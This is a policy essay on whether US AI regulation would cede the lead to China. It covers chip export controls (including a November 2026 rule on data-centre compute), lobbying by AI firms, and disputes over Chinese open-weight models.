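Investors seem to expect regulation to have a larger effect. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, according to Vesti.bg's Bulgarian news report *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared tighter rules that might slow the industry, including data centre construction. But Congress hadn't written any such rules, and a fall in share prices reflects what people expect companies to earn, not how many months of delay a rule would cause.

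Companies also object to having many different rules. In its 2025 submission to the government, OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills and asked for relief from them in exchange for voluntary cooperation with federal agencies. Fifty state laws with different definitions and deadlines could well cost companies more than one national law. This is a good reason for Congress to write a single law, but it does little to support having no law at all. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking Sacks to prepare a federal law to replace them. Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, remarks that Trump accepts only guardrails that have not yet been written.

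Regulation would most clearly hand the lead to China if it capped training in the United States alone. In Gan's model, a common limit on research stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. If only American laboratories had to obey such a limit, the extra 51 months would be far more than enough to erase a six-month lead. Anyone who wants a cap must therefore explain how to make China slow down too.

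### Whether China would slow down too

Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is wrong about Chinese law. Ross Douthat, who interviewed him for CBS, objected that Beijing at least had the guardrails of a totalitarian state. According to Lautier, Trump replied that whatever Xi says is law in China.

Since August 2023, China's rules on generative AI have required companies to file information about their algorithms with the government, pass security assessments and keep their models' answers in line with "core socialist values". No US law makes a chatbot pass a political test before the public can use it. A Chinese developer of public chatbots therefore faces more paperwork than SB 53 requires of an American one.

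The Chinese rules are less strict about development. Regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft, and the final version applies only to services for the public, so a laboratory can train a more powerful model for its own research. Abiri cites Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who calls China's approach "strategically lenient" because it avoids holding back Chinese companies in the global race. Regulators also wrote these rules mainly for political control, and a model can give politically loyal answers and still be good at breaking into computers.

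The premise that China lacks comparable rules is therefore false for a US reporting law, since Chinese companies already have similar duties, but true for a cap on training. This could change if Beijing makes its newer plans for safety standards and export limits binding.

In September 2026, China's government showed little interest in a slowdown. Asked about Amodei's essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, drawing on Bloomberg, describes his reply as a rejection of the calls to slow down. It adds that Beijing treats domestic safety rules as separate from the race abroad, and is reluctant to accept outside limits on development.

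But Guo, as quoted, didn't mention the pace of development, and the essay he was answering also called for continued restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee, who studies China at the Asia Society, told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could mean while the United States restricts its access to compute. China turned down a proposal that would have slowed AI and kept China behind, so we can't tell from its reply how it would answer an offer to slow down on equal terms.

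Before a September meeting with Xi, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Each government can use the other's reluctance to adopt AI guardrails to justify its own.

*AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports an argument that regulating the American industry would also slow China, even without an agreement to slow down, because China's progress is closely tied to the American pace. US security agencies gave this view some support in September, when they accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called the claim groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. If the accusation is true, Chinese developers would have less to learn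 from when American companies released fewer strong models.

Suppose a rule delays American developers by *d* months and Chinese developers by a fraction *f* of that. An American lead of *L* months then becomes *L* − (1 − *f*)*d*. With a lead of six months and a delay of four, the lead falls to two months if Chinese developers aren't delayed at all, and to four if *f* is one half. It stays at six if Chinese developers can advance only by following American ones. Nobody has measured *f* well, and it probably falls as Chinese models approach the frontier, because their developers have less left to copy.

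The effect of regulation on the American lead also depends on the kind of rule. A rule that delayed the release of American models but allowed research to continue would keep Chinese developers from training on those models' outputs during the delay, while American developers kept advancing. The American companies would lose revenue that pays for later research, but their technical lead could grow in the short run.

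### What losing the lead would cost

The fear of losing the lead combines at least three losses, and a rule could make one of them more likely and another less.

The most serious consequence of losing the lead to China would be military if a small lead in AI gave a large advantage in war. Amodei says a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. But armed forces need time to turn a model into working equipment, so a rival's lead of a few months might close before it affected any weapon. Hacking is an exception, because a government could use a model for it almost immediately.

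Abiri argues that leads in AI are too short to be worth giving up safety for. By his figures, the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. The gap didn't keep closing at that rate, since estimates in 2026 still put Chinese models months behind. A short lead is also easier to lose. If AI systems become able to speed up their own development, a country that is briefly ahead might gain a permanent lead. People who expect this have more reason to protect a lead of even a few months than people who expect rivals to keep catching up.

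Losing the lead would cause economic losses, but countries could recover from most of them. If Chinese companies had the best models, they would win customers and profits that would otherwise go to American companies. American businesses could still use AI, and might pay less for it, especially if the Chinese developers published their weights. But they would risk becoming dependent on a foreign supplier that could stop sharing its newer models.

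Trump has suggested that winning the AI race would itself help with the risks of AI, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He may be right if the winner uses its lead to set careful standards. But a system that escaped an American laboratory would endanger Americans even if their country were ahead.

The safety argument against a US rule succeeds only if the rule would raise the risk from Chinese developers enough to outweigh the cut in American risk. Suppose one American and one Chinese developer each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 19%. If the rule halves the American risk and leaves the Chinese risk alone, that chance falls to 14.5%. The rule makes a disaster more likely only if it raises the Chinese developer's risk above about 15%, perhaps by moving a careless company into first place.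 That could happen, but someone who makes this argument has to give a reason to expect it.

National security is also a reason both for and against regulation. A rule that keeps a terrorist group from using an American model to build a weapon protects the United States no matter which country leads. Abiri makes this point against people who treat security only as a reason to deregulate. He goes too far in claiming that deregulation harms security in the near, medium and long term alike, because the balance depends on how much danger a particular rule removes and how much delay it causes. A reporting law may prevent only a little harm but puts almost none of the lead at risk, while a cap on training could prevent much more harm but put the whole lead at risk. Weighing a catastrophe against losing the race then depends on how likely each one is.

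### The lobbying record

Technology companies were warning about China long before any serious US bill on frontier AI. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

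Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Andreessen co-founded, used the argument in 2024 against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The firm paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. Because he gave this reason instead, we can't credit the veto to the warnings about China.

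The campaigns grew the following year. American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its head said that a patchwork of state laws would let China pull ahead. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry and opposes policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI.

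OpenAI's 2025 submission on the government's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and invokes it in every policy proposal. The company used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and looser copyright limits on training data. But agreeing that China is a rival doesn't settle which policies to adopt, because other companies have used the rivalry to support opposite positions on chip exports. Anthropic says the United States must restrict them to stay ahead, while Nvidia says the country wins by selling its technology to the world.

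None of this shows that the argument is false. Whether a reporting law would slow OpenAI by three days or three months depends on the law and the company, not on whether OpenAI has hired a lobbyist. But a financial interest is a reason to distrust claims made without evidence and to ask what the speaker has left out. The website's warning about China, for example, should have included an estimate of how long the required tests would take.

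The critics have interests too. Much of the Transformer article rests on a paper that its author co-wrote. Transformer's publisher is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, which once gave OpenAI $30 million under its earlier name. Funding alone does not refute either side's argument.

*Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind all supported a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. Their support deserves somewhat more weight than a self-interested statement would, because their companies earn money by releasing better models, which gave them a clear reason to oppose a slowdown. But a slowdown that bound every company would also make it harder for smaller ones to overtake theirs.

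### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think warnings about an AI race help cause one. If American leaders announce that they intend to dominate AI, Chinese leaders have reason to fear an American victory and speed up their own work. American officials can then cite China's effort as proof that they were right. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

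In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, hostile talk that raises enmity can make the leader in the race less careful even if neither side's technology has changed.

Some evidence of the effect comes from China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in 2025. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In the United States, conservatives criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing with two Chinese scientists when he called for international cooperation on AI rules.

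These examples show that talk of a race can weaken the influence of people who favour caution, but they don't show how much it has changed what either country builds. China set its goal for 2030 before American fears of losing the race took hold, and Transformer traces those fears to that plan. Companies in both countries also have commercial reasons to hurry. Moonshot AI, for example, would have wanted customers and investors for Kimi K3 whether or not American politicians talked about dominance.

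A false warning about a race becomes true if it starts one. If Chinese leaders have sped up because they believe the United States wants to dominate them, American officials can't make them slow down just by proving that lobbyists exaggerated the threat in 2017. Those officials still have to deal with the models Chinese companies are releasing now.

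## Whether controls on chips can hold China back

The US government can't make Chinese companies test their models, but it can make it harder for them to get the chips they use for training. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, usually with a presumption that it will refuse them. If these controls work, the US can regulate its own developers more heavily, with less risk that Chinese rivals will catch up while regulation slows American companies down.

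### Why chips are the usual point of control

Chips have to travel by ship or plane, whereas ideas can cross a border in a published paper and a model's weights can be sent in a few hours. Only one developer can use a chip at a time. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips at once, and few companies can supply them. Nvidia, AMD and Intel design the leading American chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones. The machines that make chips also come from a small group of companies, including ASML in the Netherlands and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States.

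The United States can control chips made in Taiwan because its rules extend to foreign products that depend on American technology. National Law Review explains that a covered chip stays under those rules even after a foreign company builds it into a server.

The idea of managing AI through its hardware, known as compute governance, is older than the rivalry between the United States and China over AI. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay against the controls, traces it partly to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, whose contributors included Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic. The early concern was that anybody might misuse advanced AI. By the autumn of 2022, when Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described advanced computing as a matter of national security, the aim of the policy had become to slow China down.

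### From a refused licence to a weaker model

Refusing an export licence is supposed to leave Chinese developers with fewer or slower chips. That should reduce their compute for training and make their models come out later or perform worse, but each of these steps can fail.

Refusing licences reduces the supply only if Chinese buyers can't get chips elsewhere. Companies can stockpile chips before a new rule takes effect, though a stockpile loses value as newer chips come out. Smugglers can buy chips in a third country and send them to China. Ten thousand fast chips can complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a few months, so a smuggling ring could supply such a run with a tiny fraction of the world's chips. Chinese factories can also make substitutes, which is why the US controls cover chipmaking equipment.

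A Chinese developer with too few chips at home can also rent them abroad. It sends its data and code to a foreign data centre and gets back the weights of a trained model, without the chips ever entering China.

Finally, developers can make up for missing compute with better methods. Suppose researchers halve the compute needed for a given result every *h* months, and a Chinese developer has 1/*k* as much compute as the American leader. It can then match the leader's result after a delay of

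*h* × log₂ *k* months.

If *h* is eight months, a developer with half the leader's compute is eight months behind, and one with a quarter is 16 months behind. Most estimates put Chinese and open-weight models three to eight months behind. If compute were the only difference, a four-month lag would mean Chinese developers had about 70% of the leader's compute. Their real shortage could be much worse, because distillation and published American research also help them catch up. Eight months is only an assumed value for *h*, but the formula shows why halving a rival's chips doesn't halve the quality of its models.

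### The rules before November 2026

The first rule, released on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those "critical for military advantage".

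A control based on performance gives manufacturers a reason to design chips that fall just below the limit. In October 2023 the bureau changed the limits and added more technologies to its lists. Nvidia designed a chip for the Chinese market, the H20, to comply with the rules. In December 2024 the bureau restricted more chipmaking tools and added many more Chinese companies from across the chip industry to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

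In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control the flow of chips to nearly every country. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers and restricted the weights of the most heavily trained closed models. Each country in the middle tier got a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power that US rules use. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates this to roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips. A country could double its quota through an arrangement with the US government.

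The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A month earlier, though, it had blocked exports of the H20, a chip that developers use mainly for inference (running a finished model rather than training one). According to The Cairo Review, officials saw inference as the last part of AI development they could restrict through hardware, because reasoning models and AI agents need a great deal of inference.

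Nine months later, the US government loosened its controls. A January 2026 rule let companies seek case-by-case approval to ship chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is far more powerful than the H20, from the United States to China. A chip qualified for this review if its total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and it moved data to and from its memory at under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, which had also been a reason for the earlier bans.

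### The rule of November 2026

None of these rules reliably prevented Chinese companies from renting chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that they could use advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad, including in Southeast Asia. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, and the House passed his bill to extend them to remote access.

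The interim final rule released on 16 November 2026 is an attempt to do the same thing by regulation. An interim final rule binds companies before the public comments on it, and this one took effect three days after its release. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, though the Commerce Department must enforce it.

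Its main provision applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Katten lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The limit covers the combined computing power of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one large system over several buildings.

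Press accounts often give the limit as a number of chips, which depends on the chip they have in mind. Perkins Coie's comparison implies about 15,800 TPP for each high-end chip:

790,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, which is the same answer after rounding. The limit is about 570 for a chip just under the January rule's ceiling of 21,000, and it would be about 190 for a future chip with four times the processing power of an H100.

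TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take a little over four years, even if every chip ran perfectly. A Chinese company that stays under the limit can run experiments or serve customers, but it can't train a model of that size in a useful time. It could rent more computing power across several unlinked data centres, but it would struggle to combine them for a single training run.

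The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), about 40 countries already faced this requirement. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless only preapproved companies take part.

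Enforcement depends on knowing who the customers are. Suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't say, the US government presumes the supplier knows about a forbidden use. The rule also covers middlemen, such as a company outside China that rents chips to train models for a Chinese one. Chips already installed can need authorisation if their owner later starts serving a Chinese company on a large scale.

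Foreign factories now also need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the chips' designer has approved or authorised status. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to use a front company to get its own designs made abroad. The rule also affects designers in some countries friendly to America. Those with headquarters in Israel, for example, can't get authorised status, so factories need a licence to transfer such chips made for them unless the bureau has already approved the designer.

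The rule exempts compute used only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. Katten warns that the rule's introduction appears to contradict this exemption by giving operators of such systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

Put together with the earlier controls, the policy treats a Chinese company's options in quite different ways.

| What a Chinese company wants | US policy since November 2026 |
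|---|---|
| The newest chips, shipped to China | Licence needed, presumption of refusal |
| H200-class chips, shipped from the United States to China | Licence needed, case-by-case review if conditions are met |
| Chips for its own data centre in a third country | Licence needed, presumption of refusal |
| More than 12 million TPP, rented from a foreign data centre | Supplier needs a licence, case-by-case review |
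| A smaller amount, rented in the same way | No licence for the renting, unless the company uses over half of the data centre's compute |

A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a building in Shanghai than for one it owns in Malaysia. This is hard to explain if the aim is to limit Chinese compute, since the company can train the same model in either place. The treatment of large renters in the last row comes from an older control. The bureau insists that this control always applied when a Chinese company was a data centre's main user, and it has invited companies that read it more narrowly to report themselves.

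### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, shows why officials worry about both renting and smuggling. WDBO's *Trump administration moves to restrict China from indirect access to AI technology* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of the export controls. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

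The diversion is only alleged, as neither account cites a court judgment or an official finding that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a few days before the November rule, amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, but that doesn't establish where any chips went.

The size of the reported deals shows how hard enforcement is. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, then $12 billion would pay for 300,000 chips. If one in thirty were diverted, that would be 10,000 chips, enough for one very large training run. Inspectors could therefore account for almost all the chips and still miss enough to train a frontier model.

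Host countries can look for missing chips more easily than Washington can. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which could expose a data centre that has imported thousands of chips but uses too little power to run them. The US Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

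### What the controls have achieved

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how good Chinese models would be without them. The present gap of several months isn't enough to work that out. Without the controls, the gap might have been zero, or much the same, because American companies also had an early start and more money.

DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models more than two years after the first rule. The Cairo Review treats them as proof that Chinese companies could develop advanced models despite the controls, and adds that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt now more or less admits that the controls failed. Clark, by contrast, said in May 2025 that people had overhyped DeepSeek's abilities, and that it might become a closer competitor with "arbitrarily large amounts of compute". The two views can both be right, because controls can delay a strong Chinese model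 without preventing it. Clark has an interest because DeepSeek competes with Anthropic, but his explanation fits how Chinese companies behave.

Chinese companies rent chips in Southeast Asia, which suggests they don't have enough equally good ones at home, although some of that capacity may serve foreign customers or simply be cheaper. Webster's account of why they publish their models' weights also suggests a shortage, since customers can then run the models on their own chips, which helps a developer that has too few. Publishing weights also limits what the controls can do. A Brazilian company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it for its own customers isn't providing compute to a Chinese company, so the November rule's data centre control doesn't cover it.

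Renting also makes it harder to compare Chinese and American compute, because a count of the chips in China leaves out the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. A count of legal sales misses smuggled chips. Both counts make Chinese developers appear to have less compute than they do. Smugglers hide their shipments, so researchers have to estimate the trade from discovered cases or from the gap between the number of chips a country imported and the number inspectors can find there.

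Critics also argue that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. A Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience it would otherwise lack. The Cairo Review cites Huawei's effort to rebuild the entire chip supply chain inside China as a sign of how hard it is to slow the country down. But the effort alone doesn't show how much the controls contributed to it, since China had reasons to want its own chip industry before 2022. Controls on chipmaking equipment also make Huawei's chips harder to produce. Overall, the controls have probably increased demand for Chinese chips while reducing Chinese factories' ability to meet it, so their effect on the number of chips made is uncertain.

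### Whether to sell chips to China

Nvidia and David Sacks want the world to run on American technology. On this view, a chip sold in China takes a sale from Huawei and helps pay for Nvidia's next design. Such sales also keep Chinese programmers writing software for American hardware, which gives Washington something to withhold later. The Cairo Review says the controls have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and cut into their research budgets. It doesn't show how it calculated that figure, though a company that loses a large market has less to spend.

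Anthropic wants strict controls. In late 2024 Amodei called for limits on access to chips and chipmaking equipment so that AI would favour democracies over autocracies, and in March 2025 the company urged the White House's science office to keep chip export controls stringent. A customer in China can use a chip for years after buying it, including to train models that compete with American ones. China's dependence on American chips may also give the United States little leverage, because China can buy them now and switch to Huawei's when those are ready.

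Both sides have a financial interest, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones. They also disagree about timing. Suppose Chinese developers want 100 units of compute. Open sales would give them all 100, while a ban would leave them with the 30 that Chinese factories can supply. If the ban makes Chinese production grow by 60% a year, it reaches 48 units after one year, 77 after two and more than 100 after three. The ban then holds China back for two to three years, after which Nvidia has lost the market and Huawei has become a stronger competitor. People who expect AI to become dangerous within those years have good reason to support the ban, while those who expect a slow contest for customers have good reason to favor sales.

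The numbers are invented, and demand would also grow. But any argument for or against selling chips to China needs an estimate of how soon Chinese factories could replace the chips that the controls block.

### A longer lead over a more hostile rival

If the controls work, they give the United States a longer lead over China, which lets it be more cautious. They may also make Chinese leaders more afraid of an American victory. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest safety level the leader can sustain is its lead divided by the follower's enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4. Controls that lengthen the lead to 0.3 raise the safety level to 0.6 if Chinese enmity stays the same. If enmity rises to 0.75, the safety level falls back to 0.4, and if enmity rises to 1, it falls to 0.3, making the race more dangerous than it was before the controls.

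Controls therefore help only if they lengthen the lead proportionally more than they increase enmity. Leaky controls are the worst case, because smuggling and renting chips can keep the lead from growing while Beijing still sees an attempt to hold China back.

A longer lead over China also doesn't widen the gap between American companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic can both buy Nvidia's best chips.

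In 2017, according to The Cairo Review, Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The essay accuses him of now helping to run that race. He could reply that China was going to compete anyway, and that a long American lead is therefore safer than a short one.

The essay also argues that the controls have blocked an international system for AI safety and that they raise the risk of war. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI, it might attack data centres or move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. This is speculation about a decision that would have many other causes. The claim about safety is easier to check, and it is too strong. China presented a network of its own AI safety organisations in Paris in February 2025, more than two years after the first controls, and Scott Bessent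 has argued that the American lead made talks with Beijing possible. Controls can still make an agreement harder to reach, because China has less reason to accept limits on AI from a country that also limits its access to chips.

A control also does diplomatic harm sooner than it brings benefits. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November 2026, a day after the United States released the new rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). After earlier controls, China had restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, which foreign carmakers need. But data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

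## Whether governments can restrict models that anyone can download

Chip controls can delay a Chinese model, but they do nothing about one that its developer has already published. American officials accepted this limit in their first rule on weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted the weights of some closed models but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, broadly excluded published ones. The chip rule of November 2026 rescinded the entire Diffusion Rule, according to National Law Review. A government that wants to limit a published model has to act on the people who store it, run it, buy it or build products on it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints".

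### What is left to control

| Point of control | Whom the US government can bind | What a restriction would stop | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that host weights | American sites, such as Hugging Face | Easy downloads | Copies remain on foreign sites and private disks |
| Cloud services that run the model | American cloud companies | Cheap access for people without hardware | Customers move to foreign services |
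| Government purchasing | Agencies and their suppliers | Use in public systems | Suppliers may not know which model their software contains |
| Commercial use | Companies operating in the United States | Open use in products | Nobody sees what a company runs on its own machines |
| Compute for large-scale running | Chip sellers and large data centres | Services with millions of users | One attacker needs only one server |

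Hugging Face could take a model down within minutes of a government order. But anyone who already had the file could post it elsewhere, and Chinese developers have sites of their own, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

Cloud services are a stronger point of control, because most people don't own machines that can run a large model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access are often in the best position to deal with misuse. They can watch for attacks, add filters that the model lacks, and cut off customers. One proposal that Lawfare describes would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If heavy liability led American companies to stop hosting them, customers might switch to foreign hosts that don't filter anything. Requiring hosts to monitor the models could therefore prevent more harm than banning them from hosting the models.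 Even careful hosts can miss an attacker who splits the work among several providers, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warned Congress in testimony published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026).

Members of Congress have focused on government purchasing. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern". According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), it would also cover software that other companies build on those models, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using ten named Chinese developers' models, or any model substantially derived from those models through retraining, distillation, compression or merging.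 Neither bill had become law by mid-October. Suppliers could evade either bill by renaming a retrained model, because modified versions are hard to trace.

Rules on commercial use would be harder to define. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a start-up that has improved one, or a modified version hosted in Europe. He works for a venture capital firm with AI investments, but anyone drafting a ban would have to answer the same questions.

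Limits on computing power work best against large services, because a company serving millions of customers needs thousands of chips and can't easily hide them. A small criminal group can run an open-weight model on a single server that it rents or buys. For example, Beam, which the American start-up Reflection AI released in October 2026, has 501 billion weights, which fill about 500 gigabytes at one byte each. Seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold them, and a single server often has eight.

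### Banning release and banning use

A government can forbid developers in its country to publish a model, or forbid residents to use a foreign one. The two rules prevent different harms.

The value of a ban on release depends on what criminals can download from abroad. Suppose an American developer wants to publish a model that would let criminals carry out ten serious attacks a month, while the best foreign open model would let them carry out four. If a foreign developer publishes an equal model after six months, a ban on the American release prevents six attacks a month for six months, or 36 in all. If the equal model appears after two months, the ban prevents 12. If it is already available, the ban prevents none. In general, the number of attacks prevented is

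*D* × (*a* − *b*),

where *D* is the delay in months before an equal foreign model appears, *a* is the monthly number of attacks with the American model, and *b* is the number with the best foreign one. The benefit can outlast the delay if defenders use those months to repair their software.

By this reasoning, a US ban on releasing middling models would have done very little in late 2026, because the most capable open-weight models were already Chinese. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic cites an assessment by the US government's centre for AI standards that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. A ban on releasing the strongest American models would matter much more, because even Kimi K3 trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to The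 Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. But OpenAI and Anthropic already keep those models closed for their own reasons, so the ban would change little unless a leading developer decided to release one.

A ban on using foreign models has almost no effect on criminals, who are breaking the law anyway. It could still protect a government agency from a model with hidden flaws, or keep American industry from depending on a supplier that may stop publishing its models. It might also reduce Chinese influence over which technology the world builds on. These aims are reasonable, but they don't require the same measures. A ban on government purchases protects agencies without restricting what a start-up runs on its own machines, and support for American open models reduces dependence without banning anything. Nvidia, for example, has invested about $800 million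 in Reflection AI, according to Zhou.

### The dispute of July to November 2026

Some US officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open models before Kimi K3 appeared. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that the year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List. A source told Axios that this would effectively cut off Americans' access to the developers' models unless they had a licence. The list formally governs what Americans send to a listed company, so much of its effect on downloads would probably come from companies being afraid to deal with listed developers. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office had also considered an advisory discouraging American companies from using the models. Kimi K3's success revived these efforts.

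On 22 July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies sent a letter opposing such limits. Schnapper-Casteras reports that it cited a survey in which nearly half of the responding founders used open-weight models in their products. The signatories called a denial of access "a tax on intelligence" that foreign competitors wouldn't face. The survey respondents came from one investor's network and may not represent American business as a whole, but a ban on commercial use would hit companies like theirs first. Harry Godfrey, who heads a group representing nearly 200 start-ups, said a ban would threaten the existence of hundreds of companies (ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). Researchers also objected. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said losing the Chinese models would be a big problem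 for research (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

Nvidia, Microsoft and other large companies published their letter two days later. They accepted that some efforts to extract value from closed models are unlawful, but asked the government to address these with targeted legal and commercial measures rather than restrict distillation in general. The same day, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the White House was defending open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of distilling an American model. This position would let the government punish a company for how it made a model without restricting open-weight models as a whole.

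OpenAI gave mixed signals. On 22 July its spokesperson said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness", but its head of strategic futures had warned that a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism". OpenAI and Google signed the companies' letter a few days after it was published, but Anthropic did not.

Anthropic answered on 27 July with *Our position on open-weights models*, in which Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on them. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. A ban on open weights wouldn't prevent this, since the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army. His second fear is misuse, and he thinks open weights may add to that danger, but that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't apply to the people likely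 to misuse them. He asked instead for tighter limits on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

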